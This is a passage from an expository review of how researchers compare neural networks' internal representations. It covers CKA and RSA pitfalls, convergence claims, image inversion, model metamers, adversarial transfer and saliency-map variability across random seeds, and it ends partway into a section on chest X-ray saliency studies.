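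On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the network with matching positions and the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The other two networks scored much lower. On images without the pixel, all three had low scores. A network that uses one pixel can therefore appear as similar to an ordinary classifier as a second ordinary classifier does when the test images contain that pixel.

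In all three networks the pixel co-occurred perfectly with the features that the ordinary network used, but only one scored near the maximum, because the distances between classes also had to match. Dujmović and colleagues tested whether a good match could arise without using measurements from any network or brain to set these distances. They arranged six categories of images in a hierarchy, placing the pixels for animate categories near one another and, within that group, the pixels for faces near one another. The resulting network matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. When they placed the pixels at random, the match was significantly worse.

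Natural features could follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats are more like each other than like ships in shape, colour and texture. A network that used only texture and one that used only shape might therefore arrange the categories similarly. Dujmović and colleagues note that they added the misleading pixels themselves, so their experiments do not show how often this explains published results. They recommend testing systems on more varied inputs and running controlled experiments on the features involved. Researchers can also rebuild images from one network's features, which removes the other features that usually accompany them.

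### Networks that look different but compute the same thing

CKA and RSA can also understate similarity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent features of a string of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the number of ones among four other digits was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new strings, so each feature mattered equally to their outputs.

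*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activations and the hard one only about 5%. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. The network needed at least four directions to do better than chance on the hard feature.

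Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network used both parts of the representation. Adding or subtracting the easy feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the hard one. The hard feature's direction worked the same way, and a smaller change was enough to reverse the answers. The amount of variance a feature explains is therefore a poor guide to how much the output depends on that feature.

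RSA and CKA give more weight to directions with more variance, so they overstate some similarities and understate others when easy features account for more variance than hard ones. A network that computes both an easy and a hard feature looks very similar to one that computes only the easy feature. Two networks that have learned the same two hard features could also look less similar to each other than either does to a network that has learned only easy features.

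Part of the gap arises because networks learn easy features first. Training a network on the hard feature before the easy one narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest is largely because a hard feature can be computed in more ways. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also allowed for all the ways of representing the four relevant digits, the gap disappeared.

The pattern has exceptions. Standard convolutional networks represented an object's colour more strongly than its shape, as expected, but ResNets represented shape more strongly, even though they learned colour first. Some small networks trained with dropout, a method that randomly switches off neurons during training, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the imbalance just by assuming that easy features are always stronger.

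The appendix to Hermann and Lampinen's 2020 study contains a small example of how the same computation can produce different representations. The task is XOR, in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two digits is 1. A network with two hidden units can solve this in at least two ways. In the first, one unit detects whether both digits are 1 (AND) and the other whether at least one is (OR), and the answer is yes if OR is on and AND is off. In the second, one unit detects the input 01 and the other detects 10, and the answer is yes if either is on. The squared distances between the hidden representations are:

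| Pair of inputs | Network with AND and OR units | Network with units for 01 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between the two columns is −1, the lowest possible RSA score. With ordinary distances it is about −0.79, and linear CKA is 0.2. Yet the networks give the same answer on all four possible inputs, so they use the same input features. Networks A and B, which have no features in common, have a CKA of 0.81. Results for large networks are less extreme, and Hermann and Lampinen suggest the reason is that a wide layer usually contains some units of both kinds.

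Even differences in the scale of individual units can lower CKA. Suppose two networks each have one hidden unit for each of the same two independent features, which have equal variance. One network multiplies its first unit by 10, the other multiplies its second unit by 10, and the next layer in each undoes the change. The networks give the same output for every input, but the linear CKA between their hidden layers is 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can be arbitrarily close to 0 for two networks that compute the same function.

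### What the scores do measure

Despite these examples, CKA and RSA scores do contain information about where in a network a representation comes from. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match the layers of networks trained from different starting weights, which earlier scores had failed to do. Cui and colleagues repeated this with five ResNet-18 networks and found that each layer of one network was most similar to the layer at the same position in another, with or without their correction.

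Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, interpret CKA more exactly, in terms of linear probes. Suppose a random task assigns a target number to each input, and a linear probe on each network predicts those numbers using the best-fitting weighted sum of activations. Measures like CKA are equivalent to the similarity between the two networks' predictions, averaged over many such tasks. A high score means that linear probes trained on the two networks will tend to give similar results on that dataset.

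On this interpretation, 0.81 is a fair score for networks A and B. At r = 0.9, x₁ is a good substitute for x₂, so a probe could decode most of the same information from either one. But the score does not show that the networks use the same feature, because a probe measures what information is present, not what the network does with it.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained ordinary networks on handwritten digits, as well as networks with an added penalty that pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit. Both kinds were about 98.5% accurate. CKA was 0.976 both among ordinary networks and between ordinary and specialised ones, and RSA barely changed. But a measure of how the neurons' responses are organised fell from 0.958 in the first comparison to 0.502 in the second.

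The networks also differed slightly in accuracy. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary ones averaged 31.8% and the specialised ones 28.2%. This difference does not identify an input feature that only one kind used. The experiment is better evidence that CKA can miss differences between internal features. Bertram and colleagues still consider CKA scores informative about what a linear probe could read from a layer.

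*Representation biases* makes a related defence, arguing that the easy features that dominate a representation do affect the network's outputs, so networks that share only those features look alike partly because some of their computation really is the same. It offers two explanations for the high similarity scores researchers often find between different systems. The systems may share mainly the easiest features, which dominate every comparison. Alternatively, only a limited range of representations may be efficient to compute or easy to learn, in which case the similarity would extend to harder features too.

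### Do capable networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives the best-known form of the more optimistic explanation. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue there that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. As part of their evidence, they gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and found that the larger the models were, the more similarly they arranged the photographs and captions.

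Their main score was neighbour overlap. For each photograph, they found the ten other photographs that the vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly to the photograph's caption, and counted how many belonged to those ten photographs. The test used 1,024 pairs of photographs and captions from Wikipedia.

Gröger and colleagues explain why some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks share nothing. On N inputs, the CKA between two unrelated layers of d random neurons each averages about d/(N + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.5 for layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.89 for layers of 8,192. Real layers have lower chance scores because their neurons are correlated, but wider layers still tend to score higher. The expected neighbour overlap between unrelated layers does not depend on width,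 and is about 1% (10/1,023) when comparing each input's 10 nearest neighbours.

Depth adds to the problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. More layers mean more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffle the captions among the photographs many times, and find the highest score each time. If τ is the level that only about 5% of these shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

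calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

where s is the score with the correct captions. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable the language model was. After calibration this fell to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. This is why they concluded that models mainly converge on which inputs are close neighbours.

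Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also question the evidence from nearest neighbours. In a set of only 1,024 photographs, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be the few other vehicles, so two models can agree because there are no better candidates. With millions of photographs, the nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose for the vision model, but captions about the same make of car for the language model.

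When the number of candidates rose from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours in one vision model and one language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The overlap remained stable for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data, such as two vision models. It also remained stable between vision and language models when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of all candidates. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models agree on broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. They also found that the trend towards greater similarity in stronger language models levelled off among recent ones.

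Shi, Han and colleagues respond to both criticisms in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). They point out that the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024, so the larger test measures agreement on finer distinctions. At least part of the fall in overlap therefore comes from the change of scale. This fits the conclusion that models share broad categories, but the two percentages do not measure the same thing.

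Shi and colleagues' response to Gröger and colleagues concerns the highest similarity score across layers. The maximum expected by chance rises with the number of independent directions in the models' representations, and correcting for it, which is called calibration, can remove or reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through the language model or at its end, calibration did not reverse the trend. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement of representations converges.

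They also tested the claim by You and colleagues that larger-scale relationships converge. That claim relied partly on minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the shortest possible total length of links. In the vision and language models Shi and colleagues studied, about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so most of the apparent agreement on large-scale structure was again agreement on nearest neighbours.

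None of these recalibrations corrects for co-occurring features. Shuffling captions or inputs breaks every relationship between the two sets of representations, including those that exist only because different features occur together. For networks A and B at r = 0.9 and 1,024 inputs, the shuffled threshold is only about 0.004, so the calibrated CKA is still 0.81. Calibration would not remove the neighbour overlap between the ear and tail networks either.

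## Tests on images rebuilt from one network's features

In the two-number example, replacing x₂ at random separated it from x₁ and showed which network used which number. Researchers can't do the same with photographs, because ears and tails aren't recorded as separate values, and nobody knows in advance which features need separating. Image inversion avoids this problem. A researcher alters an unrelated picture until network A represents it in almost the same way as a chosen photograph, then shows the altered picture to network B. Ideally, the altered picture contains the features A uses from the photograph, without the features that merely accompany them.

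Ilyas and colleagues had used inversion to make training images. In 2022, two groups adapted it to compare networks, apparently unaware of each other's work. One group included Jones, and the other published *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022).

### How inversion works

The procedure needs a seed, which is the image to be altered, and a target from a different class. In Jones's example, the seed is a toucan and the target is a cat.

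1. Run the target through network A and record its representation in the layer before the output.
2. Run the seed through A and measure how far its representation is from the target's.
3. Calculate how a tiny change to each pixel of the seed would affect this distance, and change all the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the two representations nearly match.
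5. Show the altered seed, now called the inverted image, to network B.

If A(x) is network A's representation of an image x, t is the target and s is the seed, the procedure minimises

‖A(x) − A(t)‖ / ‖A(t)‖, starting from x = s

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. Jones's code takes 2,000 steps for each image and keeps the closest match.

Suppose network A responds only to cat tails. Adding a tail to the toucan image brings the network's representation of it closer to that of the cat, but adding ears has no effect, so the procedure never adds them. The result is a toucan with a cat's tail, which network A responds to as it would to a cat, but a network that responds only to cat ears does not. Jones emphasises that the search has to be local, because the original cat photograph, ears included, would match the target representation perfectly,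 but small changes to the toucan image don't produce that photograph.

In the two-number example, inverting through network A replaces the seed's x₁ with the target's and leaves the seed's x₂ alone. If we choose the seeds at random, the CKA between networks A and B falls from 0.81 on ordinary data to about 0, as it did when we replaced x₂ directly. Choosing each seed from a different class than its target can keep CKA above 0 when there are few classes. With two classes, the seed always comes from the opposite one, so x₂ tends to be low when x₁ is high. CKA ignores the direction of a correlation, so it is 0.37 in this case. The problem almost disappears with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, because knowing the target's class then does very little to narrow down the seed's.

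A more serious complication is that inversion doesn't copy all of A's features equally. Suppose a unit in A computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Gradient descent changes each input in proportion to its weight, so the share of the change in activation that comes from x₁ is

w₁² / (w₁² + w₂²)

With weights of 1 and 3, x₁ contributes 10% of the change and x₂ contributes 90%. The procedure therefore favours features that have a large effect for a small change in the pixels, and it may barely alter other features that A uses. A responds to the features that appear in the inverted image, but it may also use features that don't appear there.

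### Ordinary networks on inverted images

Jones's group compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022). The average CKA between architectures was 0.67 on ordinary validation photographs. The group then rebuilt images from the features of one network in each pair and calculated CKA on the rebuilt images. Jones describes this similarity as "actually quite low". The group concludes that ordinary CKA significantly overestimates similarity because features occur together within each image, and that this adds to the effect of similarity between examples.

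Nanda and colleagues found a large gap even between networks with the same architecture and training data. Their measure, STIR (Similarity Through Inverted Representations), differs from that of Jones's group in two ways. The seeds are random noise instead of photographs from another class, and the comparison involves only B's representations:

STIR(B|A) = CKA between B(X) and B(X′)

Here X is a set of original images and X′ is the set rebuilt through A. If B ignores everything that A ignores, B represents both sets the same way and the score is 1. Jones's group instead compared A's representations of the rebuilt images with B's.

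The two measures can give very different results. The two networks described earlier, which compute the same two features at different scales, had a CKA of 0.02. Their STIR is 1, because inverting through either network recovers both features exactly. The method of Jones's group still gives 0.02, because it also depends on how each network arranges the features in its representation. STIR is therefore closer to a test of whether two networks use the same input features.

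Nanda and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and compared them on 1,000 images, with these results:

| Network A, used to rebuild the images | Network B | CKA on original images | STIR | Same answer on rebuilt images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 52% and 35% |
| Robust | Robust | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 89% and 90% |
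| Robust | Ordinary | 0.536 | 0.509 | 56% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 0.536 | 0.405 | 14% |

The first two rows have two values because either network can serve as A. By CKA, the ordinary networks are slightly more alike than the robust ones, but by STIR they are much less alike. Ordinary networks of this kind are about 95% accurate, so two of them must agree on at least about 90% of ordinary test images, but they agreed on only roughly half or a third of the images rebuilt through one of them.

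Ordinary networks differed more in later layers, with STIR high near the input and falling towards the output. In robust networks, it stayed high throughout. Nanda and colleagues found a similar pattern when one network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. This fits the view that networks learn similar early features and then combine them differently. When the researchers retrained a network repeatedly, adding 5,000 images each time, the similarity between successive versions rose and then levelled off.

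### Why the order of the networks matters

Unlike CKA, STIR can give a different score depending on which network the images are rebuilt through. Suppose network A uses ears and tails while B uses only ears. An image rebuilt through A contains both, so B responds as it did to the original, but an image rebuilt through B has no tail, so A responds differently. A high STIR(B|A), the score for B on images rebuilt through A, is evidence that B uses little that A ignores. Only high scores in both directions suggest that the networks use the same features.

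This reasoning gives the wrong prediction for robust and ordinary networks. Ordinary networks use both robust and non-robust features, while robust networks rely mainly on robust ones. Images rebuilt through an ordinary network should therefore contain all the features a robust network uses. But STIR was lower in that direction, at 0.405 compared with 0.509 in the other direction, and the two networks gave the same answer on only 14% of the images. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* also reports an asymmetric overlap between robust and ordinary networks.

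Nanda and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks are insensitive to some changes that should affect them, and that robust training removes these "bad" invariances. The uneven copying described above may also contribute to the low score. Slight changes in fine details can greatly change an ordinary network's representation, so inversion can match the target almost entirely through those details. A robust network doesn't respond to them, so its representation of the resulting image stays close to that of the seed. The low score would then partly reflect which features the search happened to change, and the two networks may share visible features that it did not change.

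The images support this explanation. Klabunde and colleagues show that images inverted through ordinary networks look almost identical to the seed, while images inverted through robust networks contain recognisable parts of the target. In one example, images inverted through two robust networks gained a fish's fins and texture but not the dark background of the original photograph.

### The modified universality hypothesis

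Jones's group also found that similarity between architectures rose as the networks became more robust. Jones says this supports a modified universality hypothesis, in which different architectures converge on similar features if training constrains them enough. Studying one robust network might then reveal how all the others work. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior* (2019) had earlier proposed robust training as a way to improve the representations networks learn.

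Nanda and colleagues found evidence both for and against this hypothesis. Robust ResNets and VGG networks had high STIR scores even across architectures, but these networks were all trained by the same method, standard adversarial training. The researchers also trained ResNet-18 networks by three methods: standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART. These networks were similarly accurate and robust, yet STIR between methods was generally only about 0.5. For VGG-16, it was considerably higher. Networks can therefore achieve similar robustness in different ways, at least in some architectures.

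In 2025, Klabunde and colleagues tested the hypothesis with more datasets and measures. They used seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet, seven on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The robustness level ε, the size of the adversarial changes in training, ranged from 0 for ordinary networks to 3 for the most robust ImageNet networks. They compared only networks trained on the same dataset with the same ε.

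They used three scores besides CKA. Procrustes similarity rotates one network's representation to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Jaccard similarity compares each image's nearest neighbours in the two networks, and representation topology divergence compares how the images form connected groups. All four scores are unaffected by rotating, reflecting, uniformly scaling or shifting a representation.

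The results on inverted images agreed with those of Jones's group. As robustness increased, the representations became more similar on all three datasets, by all four measures. The networks' answers to inverted images also became more similar on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ordinary images, representations became more similar with robustness on ImageNet, but on ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10 only the nearest-neighbour score showed a significant trend.

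The paper's appendix describes making the inverted images by altering each seed in only three steps, compared with 2,000 in Jones's code. If the appendix is accurate, the matches with the targets may have been looser, especially for networks whose representations are hard to change.

### Similar representations with different answers

Klabunde and colleagues found that networks agreed less on ordinary ImageNet photographs as their robustness increased. This was partly because accuracy fell, from an average of 75.6% across the seven ImageNet architectures without robust training to 63.0% at the highest robustness level. Relative to the minimum and maximum agreement possible at each accuracy, agreement increased, but it stayed well below the maximum. Networks that had converged completely would give the same answers, so these had not.

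Klabunde and colleagues first checked whether the disagreements came from images that the networks represented differently, and found that they did not. The three measures of overall structure showed slightly more similar representations for images on which the networks disagreed than for those on which they agreed. The nearest-neighbour score was lower for the disagreements, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

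That left the final layer, which turns the representation into an answer. The researchers replaced this layer in the most robust networks with a new one that had random starting weights, and trained only the new layer for 30 passes through ImageNet. The resulting networks agreed more often than both the original robust networks and ordinary networks, except in pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new final layer performed poorly. The new layers were less accurate, which normally lowers agreement, so accuracy cannot explain the improvement.

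Earlier work had found that layers near the input settle first during training. The original final layers may therefore have differed because they had little time to adapt after the representations below them became similar. They may also have differed because each learned from images altered to fool its own network, whereas the new final layers all learned from the standard training images.

Robust networks can compute similar internal features and then weight them differently in the answer. Two such networks respond to many of the same properties of an image, but changing one of those properties may change one network's answer and not the other's. Whether they "use the same features" therefore depends on whether we compare the features they compute or how those features affect their answers.

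### Features or quirks

Inverted images are unnatural, so B's response to them may have little to do with how it processes photographs. Suppose two networks both read x₁, and each also gives a weight of 3 to one other pixel, a different one for each network. Suppose also that these two pixels are the same shade of grey in every photograph. The networks then give identical outputs on all photographs, and their CKA is 1. But when we invert an image through A, A's grey pixel accounts for 90% of the change in A's activation, and x₁ moves only a tenth of the way from seed to target. B gives no weight to that grey pixel, so its activation hardly changes. With random seeds, the CKA between the two networks on the inverted images is about 0.01.

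As with the black corners of digit images, this difference between the networks never matters in a real photograph. A low score on inverted images could therefore come from an important difference, like the one between ears and tails, or from a trivial one like this.

Nanda and colleagues provide an extreme case in their worst-case version of STIR. Instead of just matching A's representation, the search also pushes B's representation as far as possible from its original:

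minimise ‖A(x′) − A(x)‖ − ‖B(x′) − B(x)‖

The scores fell to between 0.05 and 0.10 for every pair, including the robust networks that had scored 0.93 in the standard test. Apparently, a thorough search can find images that separate almost any two networks. The worst-case score is therefore little help in deciding which pairs are more alike, and Nanda and colleagues used the standard version for the rest of their study.

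They also measured how much they had to change a real image to separate two networks in this way. The average change, measured as the distance between the lists of pixel values, was about 8.6 for two ordinary networks and 16 to 17 for two robust ones. Robust networks are harder to separate, which fits their higher STIR. But robust training also makes representations harder to change, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of shared features.

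### Evidence from model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied a similar kind of image in more detail. Metamers are physically different stimuli that produce the same response, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour to a person. The researchers made each model metamer by altering noise until a chosen layer of a network responded as it did to a natural image or sound. They kept a metamer only if the layer's responses to it and to the original matched much more closely than its responses to random pairs of training examples, and if the network put both in the same class.

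People then sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised most metamers from early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. Metamers from late layers of ordinary networks often looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing at their categories. The same was true of late-layer metamers from networks trained without labels, and from networks trained on images whose textures had been altered to make the networks rely more on shape.

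Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The others generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. Across the layers of all the networks, people and other networks recognised the same metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that each ordinary network has idiosyncratic invariances, meaning that it does not respond to differences that people and other networks detect between images.

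When other networks failed on a metamer, people usually did too. This helps to answer one version of the objection, that networks failed only because strange pictures easily confuse them. If that were so, people should often have succeeded where the networks failed. The metamers therefore seem to lack information that most observers need, although we can't tell from this how much that information matters on ordinary photographs.

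People may struggle to recognise the images because they contain too much fine noise. Feather and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty that kept the metamers smooth. People recognised metamers from an ordinary AlexNet more often with the penalty, but still less often than they recognised metamers from an adversarially trained AlexNet without it. Training with random changes instead of adversarial ones didn't produce the same improvement.

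A stronger way to make rebuilt images look natural is to use a second network trained to generate realistic images. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion* (2021) trained such a generator to reconstruct photographs from the final scores of robust and ordinary classifiers. The reconstructions help show what information the scores contain, but using them to compare features could bring back the original problem. A generator that has learned that cats with tails also have ears may add the ears even if the classifier responded only to the tail.

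### Whether robustness changes the networks or the test

The objection about unnatural images suggests another explanation for the results with robust networks. Small changes in fine detail hardly affect a robust network, so inversion has to make larger, more visible changes to the image. Other networks may recognise the resulting images because they look more like photographs, even if robust networks share no more features than ordinary networks do.

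Some of the evidence is consistent with this explanation. Nanda and colleagues found that robust pairs had slightly lower CKA than ordinary pairs on ordinary images, and scored higher only on rebuilt images. Klabunde and colleagues found that similarity rose on inverted images for every dataset, but rose consistently on ordinary images only for ImageNet.

Other results suggest that the networks themselves change. Representations of ordinary ImageNet photographs became more similar in more robust networks, which a defect in inversion cannot explain. ResNet-18 networks trained by different robust methods had STIR scores of about 0.5, although they were about equally robust. If robustness raised scores only by improving the inverted images, those scores should have been high too.

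Feather and colleagues also found that a network's robustness was a poor predictor of how recognisable its metamers were. Across 26 vision networks, people recognised metamers from more robust networks more often (rank correlation 0.73), but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised metamers much more often from the version that smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution. Other networks also recognised metamers from that version's middle layers more often.

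Adversarial training therefore seems to remove some idiosyncratic invariances, but not simply in proportion to the robustness it produces. It is still unclear how much of the measured convergence would remain if all inverted images were equally natural. Feather and colleagues note that their search doesn't sample a network's metamers evenly and might find idiosyncratic ones more easily in some networks than in others.

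### Adversarial examples that transfer

Adversarial examples are a second kind of intervention. If a small change designed to fool network A also fools network B, both networks must respond to something in that change. The evidence is stronger if B gives the wrong answer the researcher chose for A. A network can be wrong in many ways, so two networks that move towards the same wrong class are probably responding to the change in a similar way.

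In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon tested whether such changes also transfer between representations. They used inversion but limited the change in each pixel to about 6% of the full brightness range. They altered 990 photographs so that a ResNet-50 represented each one as similarly as possible to each of ten target images. They then measured the cosine similarity between other networks' representations of the altered photographs and of the targets, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction.

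| Second network | Images altered using an ordinary ResNet-50 | Using a slightly robust one (ε = 0.1) | Using a very robust one (ε = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.333 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.566 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because even unrelated images may have a fairly high cosine similarity in some networks. Within each row, the slightly robust network gave the highest of the three scores. Springer and colleagues infer that ordinary networks may share few features with one another, while a slightly robust network shares features with all of them. On this view, adversarial examples made with ordinary networks often fool other networks because the networks share a few very sensitive features, not because their features are broadly alike.

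The fall at high robustness seems to conflict with the finding by Jones's group that making a network more robust increased its similarity to every other architecture, however robust the other network was. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust networks ignore many of the fine details that ordinary networks rely on. The limit on pixel changes may also matter. Small changes have little effect on a very robust network's representation, so the altered photographs may not have matched their targets well even in the network used to make them. Jones's group set no effective limit. Springer and colleagues also found that when the second network was itself very robust, examples designed to produce a chosen wrong answer transferred better as the first network became more robust.

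Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turned transfer into a similarity score for 69 ImageNet classifiers. For each pair, they took the images that both networks classified correctly and altered them to fool one network at a time:

similarity = log(100 × the average share of altered images that fool the other network)

A small minimum value avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The score is log 100 if every altered image fools both networks. Hwang and colleagues included only networks with accuracies between 79% and 83%, so large differences in accuracy could not explain the results.

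The type of architecture, such as convolutional network or transformer, influenced the score most. The design of the first layers mattered about as much as basic components such as the activation function. These results fit the earlier finding that changing the architecture makes networks' errors more different than changing the random seed does. But the score, like error consistency, ignores which wrong answer each network gives. It also depends on the features that are easiest to disturb. Two networks could both recognise cats by their ears and still have a low score because they are most sensitive to different fine details.

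## What saliency maps show about two networks

A saliency map scores each pixel in an image by how much it affects a network's output. If two networks both label a photograph "cat", but one has high scores on the ears and the other on the tail, they may still use the same features, because maps also differ between networks that ought to be nearly identical. Two networks can also have matching maps while using different features.

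### From gradients to a similarity score

The simplest saliency map is the input gradient. Let S(x) be the score that a network gives to one label for an image x, before it converts its scores into probabilities. The saliency of pixel i is

gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

which is how fast the score changes with pixel i alone. Researchers use the score because the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1, as Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand show in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. A very confident network would otherwise have an almost blank map.

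In the two-number example, suppose networks A and B use x₁ and x₂ as their scores, so their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1) for every input. The cosine similarity of the gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is 0, although at r = 0.9 the networks agree on 86% of inputs. For the networks that weight the two numbers 0.7 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.7, it is 0.72. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ does not affect either cosine, because each entry of a gradient measures the effect of changing one number while the other stays fixed. This independence from the correlation is the main attraction of saliency maps compared with CKA, which gives these pairs 0.81 and 0.97.

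Gradients are less helpful when some inputs never vary. In the earlier example, the two networks both read x₁, but each also gave a weight of 3 to a different grey pixel. Their gradients are (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), with a cosine of only 0.1, yet the networks give identical outputs on every real photograph.

Klabunde and colleagues describe a score from Jones's group that takes the cosine similarity of two networks' gradient maps for each input and then combines the results over a dataset. Other researchers use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the two maps rank pixels by importance, so a few extreme values cannot dominate. A third option is overlap, the share of one map's highest-scoring pixels that are also among the other's. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares networks' maps with records of where people look. It rescales each map into a probability distribution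 and scores their similarity with a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The similarity expected by chance depends on the measure. If two maps each mark 10% of their pixels at random, about 10% of the pixels marked in one will also be marked in the other. For cosine similarity, the chance level also depends on whether researchers keep the sign of each gradient, and many keep only its size. Two maps of independent random noise drawn from a bell curve have an average cosine of about 0 with signs and 2/π, or about 0.64, without them. A cosine of 0.6 could therefore be strong evidence of similarity with signs, but would be no evidence without them.

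### The baseline of a different seed

To interpret a difference between two architectures, we need to know how much maps differ when the architecture stays the same and only the random seed changes. Woerl and colleagues measured this by training 30 ResNet-18 networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All 30 had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, the researchers calculated the average map μ and the standard deviation σ at each pixel across networks, and compared their overall sizes:

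SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

For plain gradients, this signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59, so the part that varied between networks was about 70% larger than the part they shared.

We can convert this ratio into an approximate cosine similarity. The dot product of two independently trained networks' maps is ‖μ‖² on average, and the squared length of each map is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖² on average. This gives

typical cosine ≈ SNR² / (1 + SNR²)

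or about 0.26 for these networks. If a ResNet and a transformer had a cosine of 0.2, it would be a mistake to attribute most of the difference to their architectures.

Woerl and colleagues also tested more elaborate methods. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, often plain black, to the image itself, then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's change from the baseline. SmoothGrad averages maps over slightly noisy copies of the image, and the researchers combined it with integrated gradients. SHAP and LIME estimate the effect of each part of the image by hiding different combinations of parts. Grad-CAM uses the activations and gradients of a late layer, so its maps are much coarser.

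| Method | SNR for ResNet-18 on Imagenette | Approximate cosine between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.386 | 0.13 |
| Input gradient | 0.589 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.681 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.695 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 2.363 | 0.85 |

Grad-CAM's high value doesn't make it the best method for comparing networks. Its maps contain no negative scores, so even unrelated maps have a positive cosine, and they are coarse, so they can differ in fewer ways. Woerl and colleagues still found individual images for which two Grad-CAM maps could lead to different interpretations.

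The baseline also depends on the kind of network. The ordinary networks that Ross and colleagues trained on mushroom and hospital data had an average squared cosine of 0.9, far above any value implied here for plain gradients. Woerl and colleagues found that adding layers and nonlinear operations to small image networks lowered the ratio, while widening the layers raised it. Deep image classifiers may therefore have unusually variable gradients.

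Starting weights account for only part of this variation. When the researchers gave all the networks in a group the same starting weights, so that they differed only because of randomness in training, the ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830. By the formula above, the typical cosine would rise only from 0.33 to 0.41.

Averaging over networks is much more effective. Because the variation is independent between networks, averaging 30 maps raises the ratio about 5.5-fold, and the averages of two separate groups of 30 should have a cosine of about 0.91. These averages are useful for comparing two training methods or studying the data. They don't help determine whether two particular networks use the same features, because averaging also removes features that one network happened to learn and another did not. Woerl and colleagues call the variation noise because they want to learn about the data, but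 they suggest that it comes partly from networks focusing on different features of the same class.

### Chest X-rays

This variation matters in medicine, where researchers use saliency maps to show where a network has found disease. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared maps from two separately trained InceptionV3 networks, then compared maps from InceptionV3 with those from another architecture, DenseNet-121. They used eight saliency methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumonia and one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). They measured how similar the maps were with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and gives identical images a score of 1.

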